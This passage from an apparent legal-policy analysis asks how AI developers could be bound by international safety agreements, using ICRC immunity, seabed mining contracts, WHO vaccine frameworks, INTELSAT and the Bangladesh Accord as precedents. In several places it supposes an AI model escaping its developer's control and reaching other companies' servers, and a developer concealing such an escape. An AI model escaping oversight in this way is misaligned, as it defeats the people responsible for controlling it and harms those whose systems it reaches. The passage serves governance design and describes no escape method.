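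Developers also lack the reciprocity available to armed groups. A group that accepts the Geneva rules can hope that its enemy will treat captured fighters better, and under Article 96(3) the enemy takes on the same duties. A developer that admits inspectors gets nothing similar from the agency. Some groups have signed Geneva Call's deeds without a matching promise from the other side, but the mine deed requires them only to give up one weapon, not to stop fighting. Reporting incidents would be a similarly limited sacrifice for a developer, but promising to pause training could mean losing its market position, because rivals could use the pause to catch up.

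To reduce that risk, the drafters could borrow a device from treaties and let the duty to pause take effect only once a set number of leading developers have deposited the same declaration. Reporting and inspection could begin with the first signature.

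## The legal status states gave the Red Cross committee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private association in Geneva, has international legal status, unlike armed groups, which gain none by accepting duties under the law of war. The ICRC makes agreements with governments in its own name, is an observer at the UN General Assembly, and has legal privileges in more than 110 states. It is the best evidence that an organisation founded under national private law can become a subject of international law.

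### How a private association acquired it

Five citizens of Geneva founded the ICRC in 1863. It remains an association under Swiss law, and no government sits on its governing body, an Assembly of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens who choose their own new members. *Tools to do the job* (Debuf, 2016) traces the ICRC's international status to the tasks that states gave it in the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Its delegates may visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and interview them without witnesses. The ICRC can run a central agency that traces missing people. It can also stand in for a "protecting power", a neutral state that looks after one side's interests in enemy territory. In 2025 its delegates visited 557 places of detention holding about 678,000 people, according to the ICRC's annual report.

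Debuf writes that lawyers recognise an international legal person by its ability to make treaties, have diplomatic relations and bring claims. The ICRC can do all three. Debuf is a legal adviser at the ICRC, but Malcolm Shaw and James Crawford also accept in their standard textbooks that it has some international personality. The reasoning resembles that of the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on the United Nations, except that states created the United Nations, whereas they only assigned tasks to the ICRC.

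States have tried to keep the ICRC's status an exception. In October 1990 the UN General Assembly made the ICRC an observer, the first that was not an intergovernmental organisation or a political entity such as a state. More than 130 governments sponsored the resolution, which cited the ICRC's mandates under the Geneva Conventions. Italy's representative, speaking for the sponsors, insisted that the decision could not be a precedent for non-governmental organisations, and the representatives of India and the United States agreed. The Assembly nevertheless admitted the International Olympic Committee in 2009 and the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, in 2016. But observer status carries no vote and does not in itself give an organisation duties or immunities.

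National lawmakers were just as careful. The US State Department refused for several years to treat the ICRC as an international organisation, until Congress changed the law and President Reagan applied the change by executive order in 1988. The statute, the U.S. Code's *Immunities for International Committee of the Red Cross*, bases the exception on the ICRC's "unique status as an impartial humanitarian body". Australia wrote a separate section for the ICRC when it amended its law in 2013, so that no other organisation would benefit by accident.

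### What the status consists of

In most countries, a bilateral treaty sets out the details of the committee's legal status, usually called a status or headquarters agreement. Debuf counted 95 of these treaties in 2015, and eight more countries had granted privileges by national law alone. A decade later, the total had passed 110 states (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025, *Inviolability in the digital era*).

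In a public agreement, the *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss Federal Council* (1993), the ICRC's home country recognises its "international juridical personality" and guarantees its independence. Swiss officials may not enter its buildings without consent, and its archives are inviolable wherever they are. Swiss courts cannot normally hear cases against it, but they can hear claims over car accidents, disputes with staff, and counterclaims directly related to a case the ICRC has brought. Staff keep their immunity for official acts after they leave.

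In return, the ICRC must cooperate with Switzerland to prevent abuse of its immunities and must provide a way to settle contract disputes and other private claims. Its president must waive a staff member's immunity if, in the president's view, the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the ICRC's interests. Either Switzerland or the ICRC can take a disagreement between them to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose award is binding. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and if those two cannot agree on a chair, the President of the International Court of Justice can choose one.

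This arbitration clause is the most useful part of the agreement for anyone drafting an AI safety agreement. It shows that a state and a private association can accept duties to each other under an international agreement and let an outside body decide whether either has breached them. However, the ICRC's duties mostly limit its own privileges, and none resembles a promise to stop a dangerous activity. Either side can also leave on two years' notice, which would be a short commitment for a developer.

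Governments justify the privileges by what the ICRC needs for its work. Under Article 15 of the Swiss agreement, the immunities exist to ensure that the ICRC can function freely, and not to benefit its staff personally. The UK Parliament's *Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and International Committee of the Red Cross (Status) Act* (2025) lets the government grant the ICRC immunity by order. Ministers said in the debates recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and International Committee of the Red Cross (Status) Bill* (2024) that "functional need" would determine the extent of the privileges.

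### The interpreter who could not testify

A criminal case from the war in Bosnia shows how far this reasoning can go. In February 1999 the prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked to call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness against Blagoje Simić and four other defendants. The interpreter had accompanied ICRC staff on visits to places of detention and had offered to testify. The ICRC objected because he had signed a pledge of discretion when he worked there.

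The judges excluded his evidence that July. Their reasoning in *The Prosecutor v. Simic et al.* (1999) had four steps:

1. States gave the ICRC its tasks in the Geneva Conventions, so the conventions must also give it the powers it needs to carry them out.
2. To visit prisoners, it needs the trust of the authorities who hold them.
3. Those authorities would be likely to refuse access if they thought that ICRC staff might later testify about what they had seen.
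4. The states that ratified the conventions therefore accepted a duty to keep such information out of court. Because 188 states had ratified and their general practice was consistent with the rule, it was also customary law.

The majority concluded that it could not weigh this right against the need for evidence, however important the witness. The ICRC conceded to the ICTY that nobody could fully verify the danger described in the third step, because its staff had not testified about conflicts since the Second World War.

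Judge David Hunt agreed that the interpreter should not testify but rejected an absolute rule against such testimony. He doubted that states had accepted one for international criminal courts, which hardly existed when they adopted the conventions. He thought a court might need the final say, for example, when only an ICRC employee could show that a defendant was innocent, or when an employee's evidence was vital to proving guilt in an exceptionally important trial.

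States sided with the majority when they wrote the rules of the International Criminal Court. Under Rule 73, ICRC information is privileged unless the organisation waives the privilege or has already made the information public. If the judges consider the information of great importance, they must consult the ICRC, but they cannot compel it to testify. They may still use the same evidence from an independent source.

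### Why a developer should not have the same status

If the developer of the escaped model had the ICRC's privileges, investigators could not enter its offices or seize its logs without its permission. Its engineers could decline to testify, even years after leaving. The company whose servers the model reached would struggle to sue. Giving the developer this status to make it answerable abroad would also remove it from the jurisdiction of its home courts.

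A developer also lacks the two things that led states to grant the ICRC its status. No treaty gives it a public task, and it isn't neutral, since it competes with other developers and sells to governments that have rivals. Some developers do work of public value, such as medical research or finding security flaws, but a company can do that work under ordinary law. If immunity extends only as far as a function requires, a developer would get none for training and selling AI models, because neither activity requires it.

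The ICRC precedent shows that a body founded under private law can hold rights and duties under international law, but not that states would accept a profit-making company in the same role. A drafter who relies on it to bind a developer directly should state expressly that the agreement gives the developer no immunity.

### An inspecting body with ICRC-style protection

The ICRC's status would suit an independent body that inspects AI developers much better than it would suit the developers themselves. Such a body would have a public task, and it would need to enter laboratories in rival countries, handle trade secrets and publish criticism without being sued by every company it criticised. It could also borrow the ICRC's rules on neutrality. According to Debuf, members of the ICRC's Assembly may not hold high public office in Switzerland or work for an organisation that favours one side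 in a conflict. The equivalent rule for an AI inspectorate would bar anyone who works for a developer or owns shares in one.

States would not have to found this body themselves. Switzerland already gives privileges to what its law calls quasi-governmental organisations, including the World Anti-Doping Agency, a private foundation that oversees drug testing in sport. It also has an agreement with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2022), a private mediation organisation in Geneva, that guarantees the Centre's independence and protects its archives. Neither organisation has a mandate in the Geneva Conventions, so a body can be protected in one country without a universal treaty mandate like the ICRC's. The same protection would be much harder to obtain in the countries where the developers are.

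An AI inspectorate would also need strong protection for its data, because a thief could learn from its files how to attack a model. The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, in force since September 2023, offers a template. It covers servers, software and stored data, including those in a commercial data centre that the ICRC rents. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that inviolability obliges the government not only to avoid interfering with these things but also to protect them from others.

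An inspectorate should not copy the ICRC's rule on testimony in full. The ICRC offers confidentiality in return for access because a warring party can often turn it away. A developer that had agreed to inspections in advance would break its promise by refusing entry, so inspectors would have less reason to offer secrecy in return for cooperation. Inspectors might also hold the only evidence of a breach. If they could never give that evidence to a tribunal, the developer's safety duty would be unenforceable in those cases.

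Judge Hunt's approach fits better. It protects confidential material in general but lets the tribunal order disclosure when the evidence is vital. The British statute offers a simpler compromise, allowing ministers to shield confidential ICRC information held by the government from disclosure in civil cases but not in criminal ones.

### Would party status let companies write the rules?

The ICRC's history also gives some support to critics who fear that companies with a legal status would gain a say in lawmaking. The organisation prepared drafts of the 1949 conventions, and it votes alongside governments at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Few people mind, because it has nothing to sell, but a developer would have a direct financial interest in weak safety rules. If it became a party to the agreement, it might expect to vote on amendments and help interpret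 the text. Matos objects to giving companies a share in lawmaking because of this danger.

However, companies already influence treaties without being parties to them. *The Business of Treaties* (Durkee, 2016) describes how businesses form international coalitions and lobby treaty negotiators directly. For example, a business working group campaigned for the 2001 Cape Town Convention, which makes it easier to finance aircraft and other mobile equipment. The legal scholar Roy Goode considered that campaign indispensable. Durkee found no international law that regulates such lobbying, whereas American law requires lobbyists to disclose their activities. AI developers have this kind of influence too, as Zuckerberg's part in the White House accord showed.

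Excluding developers from an agreement would therefore leave them with influence over its text but no obligations. That is a good reason to let them accept duties, but it does not justify giving them votes. Durkee sets out two ways to regulate business participation. In an "administrative" model, public officials make the decisions, and rules limit private influence on them. In a "market" model, governments and companies bargain as equals under a contract. An AI agreement could combine the two. A developer would accept its duties by contract and have a right to be heard when accused of a breach, while only governments would decide on amendments and appoint inspectors.

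The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried to set limits of this kind. Daugirdas (2026) reports in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that by 2012 the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation was the WHO's second-largest contributor, after the United States, and had earmarked nearly all the money for projects it chose. Developing countries led the push for rules on dealing with private bodies, which the WHO adopted in 2016 as the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. The WHO must now assess the risks before it works with a company, foundation or campaign group, and it publishes a register of those it deals with. It refuses to engage with the tobacco and arms industries.

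An AI inspectorate could not refuse to deal with the industry it inspects, but it could disclose its meetings with developers and the drafting changes they request. It should also avoid depending on their donations. If developers have to pay for inspections, the agreement should set their fees by formula and let the inspectors decide how to spend the money.

Daugirdas is less worried about capture in general, because states admit private actors to international bodies and can remove them again. After more than a hundred countries had adopted accounting standards written by a private board, critics objected that the board was unaccountable, and it came under a monitoring body controlled by states. Daugirdas also cites a dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company limited how the government could use its AI. But in that case the government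 was defending its own freedom of action. A government might be less eager to defend an international safety rule against a developer it depends on.

Voting rules also don't affect the bargaining before anyone signs. A developer that is free to refuse can demand a weaker text in exchange for its signature. Governments can resist only if the developer gains nothing by refusing, as under the EU's AI Act.

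## Contracts between companies and international bodies

Developers would find it harder to refuse an agreement, or to demand a weaker text in exchange for signing, if they needed something that only signatories could have. A few international bodies have used this kind of leverage for decades. Usually, states bind themselves by a treaty that creates a body, and companies that want what the body controls sign binding contracts with it. Each company then owes its duties under the contract directly to the body.

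### How a company gets a seabed contract

Seabed mining has the most complete system of this kind. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, called the Area, is the common heritage of mankind, and no state or company can own any of it. The International Seabed Authority, which is based in Jamaica and has more than 170 members, controls mining in the Area. The United States has never ratified the convention. Mining companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the Pacific floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese.

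A company that wants to explore for nodules goes through five steps:

1. It finds a sponsoring state, a member that vouches for it and must supervise it. The company must have that state's nationality, or the state or its nationals must effectively control the company.
2. It submits a plan of work, proof of its finances and technical ability, and a fee of $500,000. It also promises in writing to comply with the Authority's rules and decisions and to accept its control.
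3. It normally proposes an area large enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority keeps one part for developing countries and for its own future mining arm, the Enterprise.
4. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts that the member states elect, reviews the application.
5. The Council, made up of 36 member states, decides. If the experts recommend approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. The Authority and the company then sign a contract for 15 years.

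By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The contractors include companies, governments and state agencies. None may mine commercially yet, because the Authority's members have not agreed on rules for commercial mining.

Companies sign because a contract gives them the exclusive right to explore their area, and almost every country recognises that right. Investors would hesitate to pay for years of surveys if a rival could take the nodules.

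### Duties, penalties and courts

The standard contract terms appear in the International Seabed Authority's *Law of the Sea* (2001), a collection of its basic documents. A contractor must carry out its exploration programme, monitor its effects on the environment, train people from developing countries, report every year and let inspectors board its ships. Under the current rules, it must also promptly report any incident that causes or threatens serious harm to the marine environment. This duty is very close to the one an AI developer would have after a model escaped.

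Under the convention, the Authority can warn a contractor and fine it in proportion to the breach. It can suspend or terminate the contract only if the contractor ignores warnings and commits "serious, persistent and wilful" violations of the contract's fundamental terms, or disobeys a final ruling. The standard terms add insolvency as a ground. The Authority has apparently never terminated an exploration contract for a breach in the quarter of a century it has been issuing them.

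Except for the warning, none of these penalties can take effect until the contractor has had a reasonable chance to go to court. The Council can, however, issue emergency orders to suspend or change operations that threaten serious environmental harm. An AI agreement would need the same emergency power, because an escaped model could spread widely while a case was still in court.

Either side can sue the other before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of 11 judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. It is one of very few international courts in which a company can be the defendant. Four rules define what the Chamber can do:

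- It can hear disputes over the contract and over conduct that harms the other side. A company can also sue if the Authority refuses it a contract.
- Either side can instead take a dispute about the meaning of the contract to commercial arbitration. If the case turns on the convention itself, the arbitrators must refer that question to the Chamber.
- The Chamber may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own or strike down the Authority's rules.
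- Courts in every member state must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court.

The convention also makes international law govern the contract, so the arrangement does not depend on Dupuy's theory of internationalised contracts. If a contractor polluted a country's fishing grounds, the country could not sue the contractor before the Chamber, because the country is not a party to the contract. It could sue the sponsoring state there. Individual victims would have to use national courts.

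### The sponsoring state and the gap in liability

Two applications made in 2008 raised the issue of a sponsoring state's duties. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by Nauru (now officially Naoero), and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), sponsored by Tonga, applied for contracts in areas that the Authority had reserved for developing countries. Nauru then worried that an accident could cost more than it could pay. In 2010 it proposed asking the Chamber what a sponsoring state could be liable for, and the Council sent the Chamber three questions.

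In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea unanimously found that a state sponsoring a contractor owes due diligence. The state must make suitable laws, supervise the contractor and enforce the laws against it, but it does not have to guarantee that the contractor will obey the rules. It also has direct duties, such as taking precautions when the science is uncertain and making sure that the contractor assesses its environmental impact.

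The judges held in the opinion that a state cannot adequately supervise a company through a private agreement alone and also needs laws and administrative measures. By that standard, the White House accord of September 2026 would not be adequate supervision of a developer. The judges also held rich and poor countries to the same basic standard, because companies might otherwise register in "sponsoring States of convenience" with weak rules. AI developers could seek out lenient sponsors in the same way.

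The opinion left a gap in liability. A contractor must pay for damage that its wrongful acts cause, but the sponsoring state must pay only if it failed in its own duties and this failure contributed to the damage. If the state met its duties and the contractor goes bankrupt, nobody has to pay for the damage the contractor can't cover. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such cases. The draft rules for commercial mining include a compensation fund, but the rules are still under negotiation.

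The same gap could be much wider for AI. An escaped model could cause losses larger than a young developer's value, even if the developer's host state had passed and enforced reasonable laws. Oil pollution treaties deal with a similar problem through an international fund that pays victims when the shipowner's money is not enough. Companies that receive oil by sea finance the fund. Frontier developers could finance a similar one through a levy on the computation they use for training.

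### The Metals Company's American permit

NORI and TOML now belong to The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm. By 2025, NORI had held its exploration contract for nearly 14 years and still could not mine. In 2021, Nauru tried to hurry the Authority's members by invoking a provision that gave them two years to finish the rules, but they missed the deadline.

In March 2025 another subsidiary, TMC USA, announced it would apply for permission to mine under a 1980 American statute. The Authority's Council learned of this just before the last day of a two-week meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such permits, including for international waters, and TMC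 USA applied a few days later.

The group's structure made this possible, because NORI and TOML have contracts with the Authority and TMC USA does not. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that TMC USA wants to mine the areas where NORI has exclusive exploration rights. The campaign group Greenpeace told the Council that TMC USA's American application used data that TMC's subsidiaries had collected under the Authority's contracts. If so, the group benefited from the international contracts while preparing to mine without them.

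#### The Authority's inquiry

In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their duty to act within the convention's legal framework. The Authority wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026. All of them denied any problem, and NORI added that the request was unlawful, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

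In March the Authority put three further questions to NORI, asking whether it had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the convention, whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights, and whether it had shared its exploration data with outsiders. NORI asked for the legal basis of these questions before it would answer. On 5 June, NORI and TOML sued the Authority in the first contentious case brought before the Chamber.

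NORI wanted the judges to halt the inquiry. On 18 July they unanimously ordered milder measures. The Authority had to follow due process and give NORI enough information to respond meaningfully, and both sides had to avoid making the dispute worse (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). TMC presented this as a victory (The Metals Company, *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions*, 2026). The Authority replied that the orders did not prejudge the case (International Seabed Authority, *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, 2026).

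Two days later, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years. It had little room to refuse under its earlier decisions and the 1994 agreement that amended the mining rules. A contractor is entitled to an extension if it has tried in good faith to follow its work plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control. Several governments insisted that the extension did not clear NORI of any breach. Greenpeace had warned that failing to impose consequences would look like permission for companies to act on their own.

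#### Where both sides stand

As of late 2026, the main case is still pending and the inquiry is unfinished. The Council has given its experts until the end of its July 2027 session to provide NORI and TOML with the information they are owed. The Authority's members discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention, but could not reach consensus.

The American application has moved faster. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) certified TMC USA's exploration application, and conservation groups challenged the certification in court on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November TMC said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine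 Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies have also sought areas under American law, and by October these were comparable in size to the areas under the Authority's contracts, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

An American permit would not free the United States from all international duties. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary law still obliges the country to prevent pollution and require environmental assessments before mining. In Mathlouthi's view, leaving the international system concentrates responsibility on the state that issues the licence. That may help governments with a complaint against the United States, but it gives the Authority no contract claim against TMC USA.

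TMC also has a fair complaint. It joined a system that was supposed to lead to mining, but the Authority's members failed for years to adopt the rules. A company has less reason to stay in an international system if it doesn't receive the promised benefits. An AI agency should therefore be able to provide its main benefit as soon as the first developer signs.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in the contracts. Each binds only the subsidiary that signed it, so the parent company can set up another subsidiary outside the system. The Authority's members are now discussing whether their mining rules should include statements of liability from parent companies. An AI contract should bind the parent and make it responsible for every company it controls. Otherwise, a developer could sign through one subsidiary and train its most dangerous model in another.

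The Authority was also slow. It took almost a year from TMC USA's announcement to ask NORI detailed questions, and the exchange may take more than two years to complete. The judges issued their first order in only six weeks. An AI agency would need a fixed deadline for developers to answer its questions and the power to act if they don't, since a developer could train several new models in two years.

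### Vaccine makers and the influenza framework

Binding a company does not always require a treaty. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratory network after a foreign company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. The government objected that Indonesians might not be able to afford the vaccine. But the network needed samples to track the disease, and manufacturers needed them to make vaccines.

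In May 2011, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework at the World Health Assembly. Under the framework, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that use the samples provide something in return. The framework is not a treaty. The Assembly adopted it by resolution, so no parliament had to ratify it, but the contracts that the WHO signs with manufacturers are binding.

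Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine production to the WHO as it comes off the line;
- reserve at least 10% of that production for the WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments;
- reserve antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
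- grant such licences without royalties.

The 10% is a starting point for negotiations, and the framework allows a range of 5% to 20%. Many manufacturers combine donated doses with reserved ones. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay annual contributions, which total about $28 million a year and cover half of the network's running costs. Disputes over a contract can go to binding arbitration on terms that both sides accept.

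More than a dozen makers of vaccines and antivirals, including GSK and Sanofi, have signed, mainly to secure access to virus samples through the WHO's network. A manufacturer without the right virus loses time at the start of a pandemic, when a few weeks can matter a great deal. The promise was also easier to accept because it requires little of them until a pandemic begins. Signing made the companies look good too, but the framework does not rely on that.

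No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. Their host states might also stop exports. In the 2009 pandemic, the Australian manufacturer CSL supplied its own country before completing its American orders. The WHO's most obvious sanction is to withhold samples, but it would be reluctant to delay a vaccine during a pandemic. An AI agency would have the same problem if its main sanction were to cut a developer off from safety information.

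Technology has also weakened the bargain. The framework's contracts apply to companies that receive physical samples, but laboratories can now build an influenza virus from a published genetic sequence, so a company that works only from the sequence may never need to sign. Access to samples, which persuaded manufacturers to sign in 2012, could therefore become a much weaker incentive even if no government changes its policy.

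### The Pandemic Agreement's missing contracts

Governments tried to extend the bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, a manufacturer that joins the system would sign a contract with the WHO and aim to provide 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. It would have to donate at least 10% of its production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Governments still have to agree on an annex that sets out how countries share pathogens and genetic data, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex.

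That annex is unfinished. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year and told them to work on "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". African states and the European Union have proposed rival systems. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where laboratories and databases would keep the material, who could use it, and when users would have to give something back.

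The negotiators also disagree about how much of the contract to fix in advance. Some want complete standard contracts in the annex, while others want only minimum requirements so that the WHO can negotiate with each manufacturer. More than 80 states had submitted draft standard contracts by December 2025. A fixed text, like Geneva Call's deeds for armed groups, prevents a powerful company from bargaining its duties away, but it may deter companies whose products or capacities do not fit. An AI contract could set the same duties to report and admit inspectors for every developer and leave only technical details, such as which data centres inspectors visit, to a schedule for each one.

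After talks in November 2026, WHO member states repeated their aim of finishing the PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). They are also discussing whether to exclude influenza viruses (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Excluding them could leave influenza under the 2011 framework, which already has contracts in place.

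The Assembly adopted the treaty before settling the terms of the exchange, so the WHO does not yet have a Pandemic Agreement contract to offer. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by testing a model contract with a few developers and having it ready when states adopt the treaty.

### How Comsat signed for the United States

The satellite organisation INTELSAT gave a private company a more prominent role. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, when few countries could afford to build a global satellite network alone. Under its permanent structure, in force from 1973, states joined a treaty, and each state then either signed a linked Operating Agreement or designated a public or private telecommunications organisation to sign it.

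For most countries, the signatory of INTELSAT's Operating Agreement was a state telephone administration. The United States designated Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962 and whose shares were traded on the stock market. Comsat signed the agreement alongside governments and their telephone administrations and had duties to INTELSAT in its own name, although it was not a party to the treaty.

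The duties were mainly financial. Signatories contributed capital roughly in proportion to their use of the satellites and received a share of the revenue. A signatory that did not pay had its rights suspended and could eventually lose its status as a signatory. Its government then had to become the signatory itself, designate another organisation or leave INTELSAT. Disputes between INTELSAT and a signatory could go to arbitration.

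Comsat had strong reasons to take part. It was the only company that could buy INTELSAT capacity for the American market. It resold that capacity to carriers such as AT&T, and it earned a return on its investment. It started with 61% of the investment in the network and managed the system in the early years. American regulators supervised its profits, and the government instructed it on matters of foreign policy.

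INTELSAT is the best precedent for having a company sign an instrument within a treaty system. Its rule on replacing a signatory is worth copying, because a government that had to find a substitute for its developer or give up the benefits for the whole country would have a reason to make the developer comply. But the arrangement works only if the developer's host state has joined the treaty. INTELSAT's signatories also voted on its business in proportion to their investment, which would be a poor model for a body that has to inspect its own signatories.

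The benefit did not last here either. In the 1980s the United States began to license private competitors to INTELSAT, and the first, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables also took much of the traffic. INTELSAT turned its network into a private company in 2001, and a small intergovernmental organisation remained to oversee the company's public service obligations.

### What AI developers could be offered

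Miners signed for exclusive rights, vaccine makers for virus samples and Comsat for its place in a satellite network. AI developers already have computing power, data and customers, so a new agency would have nothing comparable of its own. Its member states would have to provide the benefit. The main candidates are:

| Benefit | Closest precedent | How a developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
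| A certificate that opens the markets of all member states | The seabed contract's widely recognised rights | Sell elsewhere, or use its models only internally |
| Government contracts | Comsat's exclusive role for the United States | Rely on private customers or its own government |
| Advanced chips, electricity and sites for data centres | INTELSAT's shared satellites | Build at home or find another supplier |
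| Restricted test material and warnings about attacks | Virus samples | Rely on its own research or national agencies |

Market access looks like the most promising incentive. If the EU, Japan, Brazil and several other large markets agreed to accept one agency's certificate, developers with a contract would go through one evaluation instead of a separate one in each country. The savings alone would attract companies that already want to comply. To bring in a reluctant developer, the states would have to require the certificate for selling frontier models, and their combined market would have to be large enough that losing it would hurt the developer's business.

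Critics could object that a contract signed under such pressure amounts to regulation. The objection has some merit, but seabed miners also cannot lawfully mine under the convention without a contract. Unlike national regulation, the contract would also keep a developer bound to the agency even if a member state repealed its own statute.

Chips could give states more leverage because few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that print them. But the most important of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so an agency could promise a supply only with those governments' help. Chinese developers can also use domestic chips. A promise of electricity and land in member states would be easier to keep, and some of the developer's data centres would then be within reach of those states' inspectors and courts.

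Access to restricted information would be a suitable incentive for a narrower agreement. Governments have information about biological weapons and foreign hacking that developers need to test their models properly, and an agency could share some of it with signatories that protect it well. The agency could also collect warnings about escaped models and new methods of attack from every signatory and circulate them to all. Access to this information would probably persuade developers to report incidents, but few would accept a limit on training in return. The largest developers may already get such information from their own governments.

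Experience in all three industries suggests that a benefit will keep companies in a contract only while it is hard to get elsewhere. A rival permit, a published gene sequence and a competing satellite each gave companies a way around the original system. States offering market access should therefore agree not to give the same access to developers that have not signed a contract, and should review the offer regularly as the technology changes.

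Certifying individual models would still leave out those that a developer uses only in its own laboratories. The member states could instead certify the company, on conditions that cover how it handles all its models, released or not. If a developer then concealed that a model had escaped during testing, it would risk losing its sales of every other model in those countries.

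## Company agreements with inspections and penalties

A company can also bind itself across borders by ordinary contract, without a treaty. Clothing brands signed one with trade unions to make factories in Bangladesh safer, and the cigarette maker Philip Morris International signed one with European governments to keep its products away from smugglers. Both contracts gave outsiders a way to check on the companies and let the other side take them to arbitration.

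### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed garment factories that supplied Western brands, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Within three weeks two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, had a five-year contract ready for brands to sign, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). At least 24 companies, including H&M, Inditex and Primark, had agreed to sign by 14 May, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety released* (2013). About 200 eventually signed, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*. Their suppliers employed about 2.5 million workers in about 1,600 factories.

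The factory owners did not sign. Instead, each brand promised the unions that it would use its buying power to make its suppliers comply. Factories that together made at least 65% of a brand's Bangladeshi output had to accept full inspections and repairs. The rest had to accept a first inspection, and repairs if the inspectors found a high risk.

A steering committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, union or factory at the same time. The committee had three brand seats, three union seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. It could not interfere with the inspection schedule or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Each report was to go to the factory, the brands and the workers' representatives within two weeks, and to the public within six. The White House accord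 of September 2026 does not give its auditors these protections.

The brands paid for the inspectors in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to make factories carry out repairs by fixed deadlines and keep paying workers for up to six months if a factory closed for the work. If a factory refused to cooperate, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Over the years, more than a hundred factories lost the right to supply the signatories because they refused to cooperate.

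The Accord published a list of factories and their hazards but kept secret which brands bought from each factory. Customers could therefore learn that a building was dangerous but not which brands used it, and only the parties to the Accord could easily hold a particular brand to its promises.

### The two union cases

A dispute went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The arbitration clause was badly drafted. As Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* points out, it named no governing law, legal seat or arbitration rules, so it was unclear which court the unions should turn to if a brand refused to take part.

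In 2016 the unions nevertheless brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague that administers such disputes. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* describes the central questions as whether the brands had made their suppliers finish repairs on time and whether they had negotiated prices that let the suppliers afford the work. The brands objected that the tribunal could not hear the claims, but it rejected their objections on 4 September 2017, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017).

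Both brands then settled, the first in December 2017 and the second in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supply chain workers, according to IndustriALL. Neither brand's name is public. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018)), after the brands had met the settlement terms.

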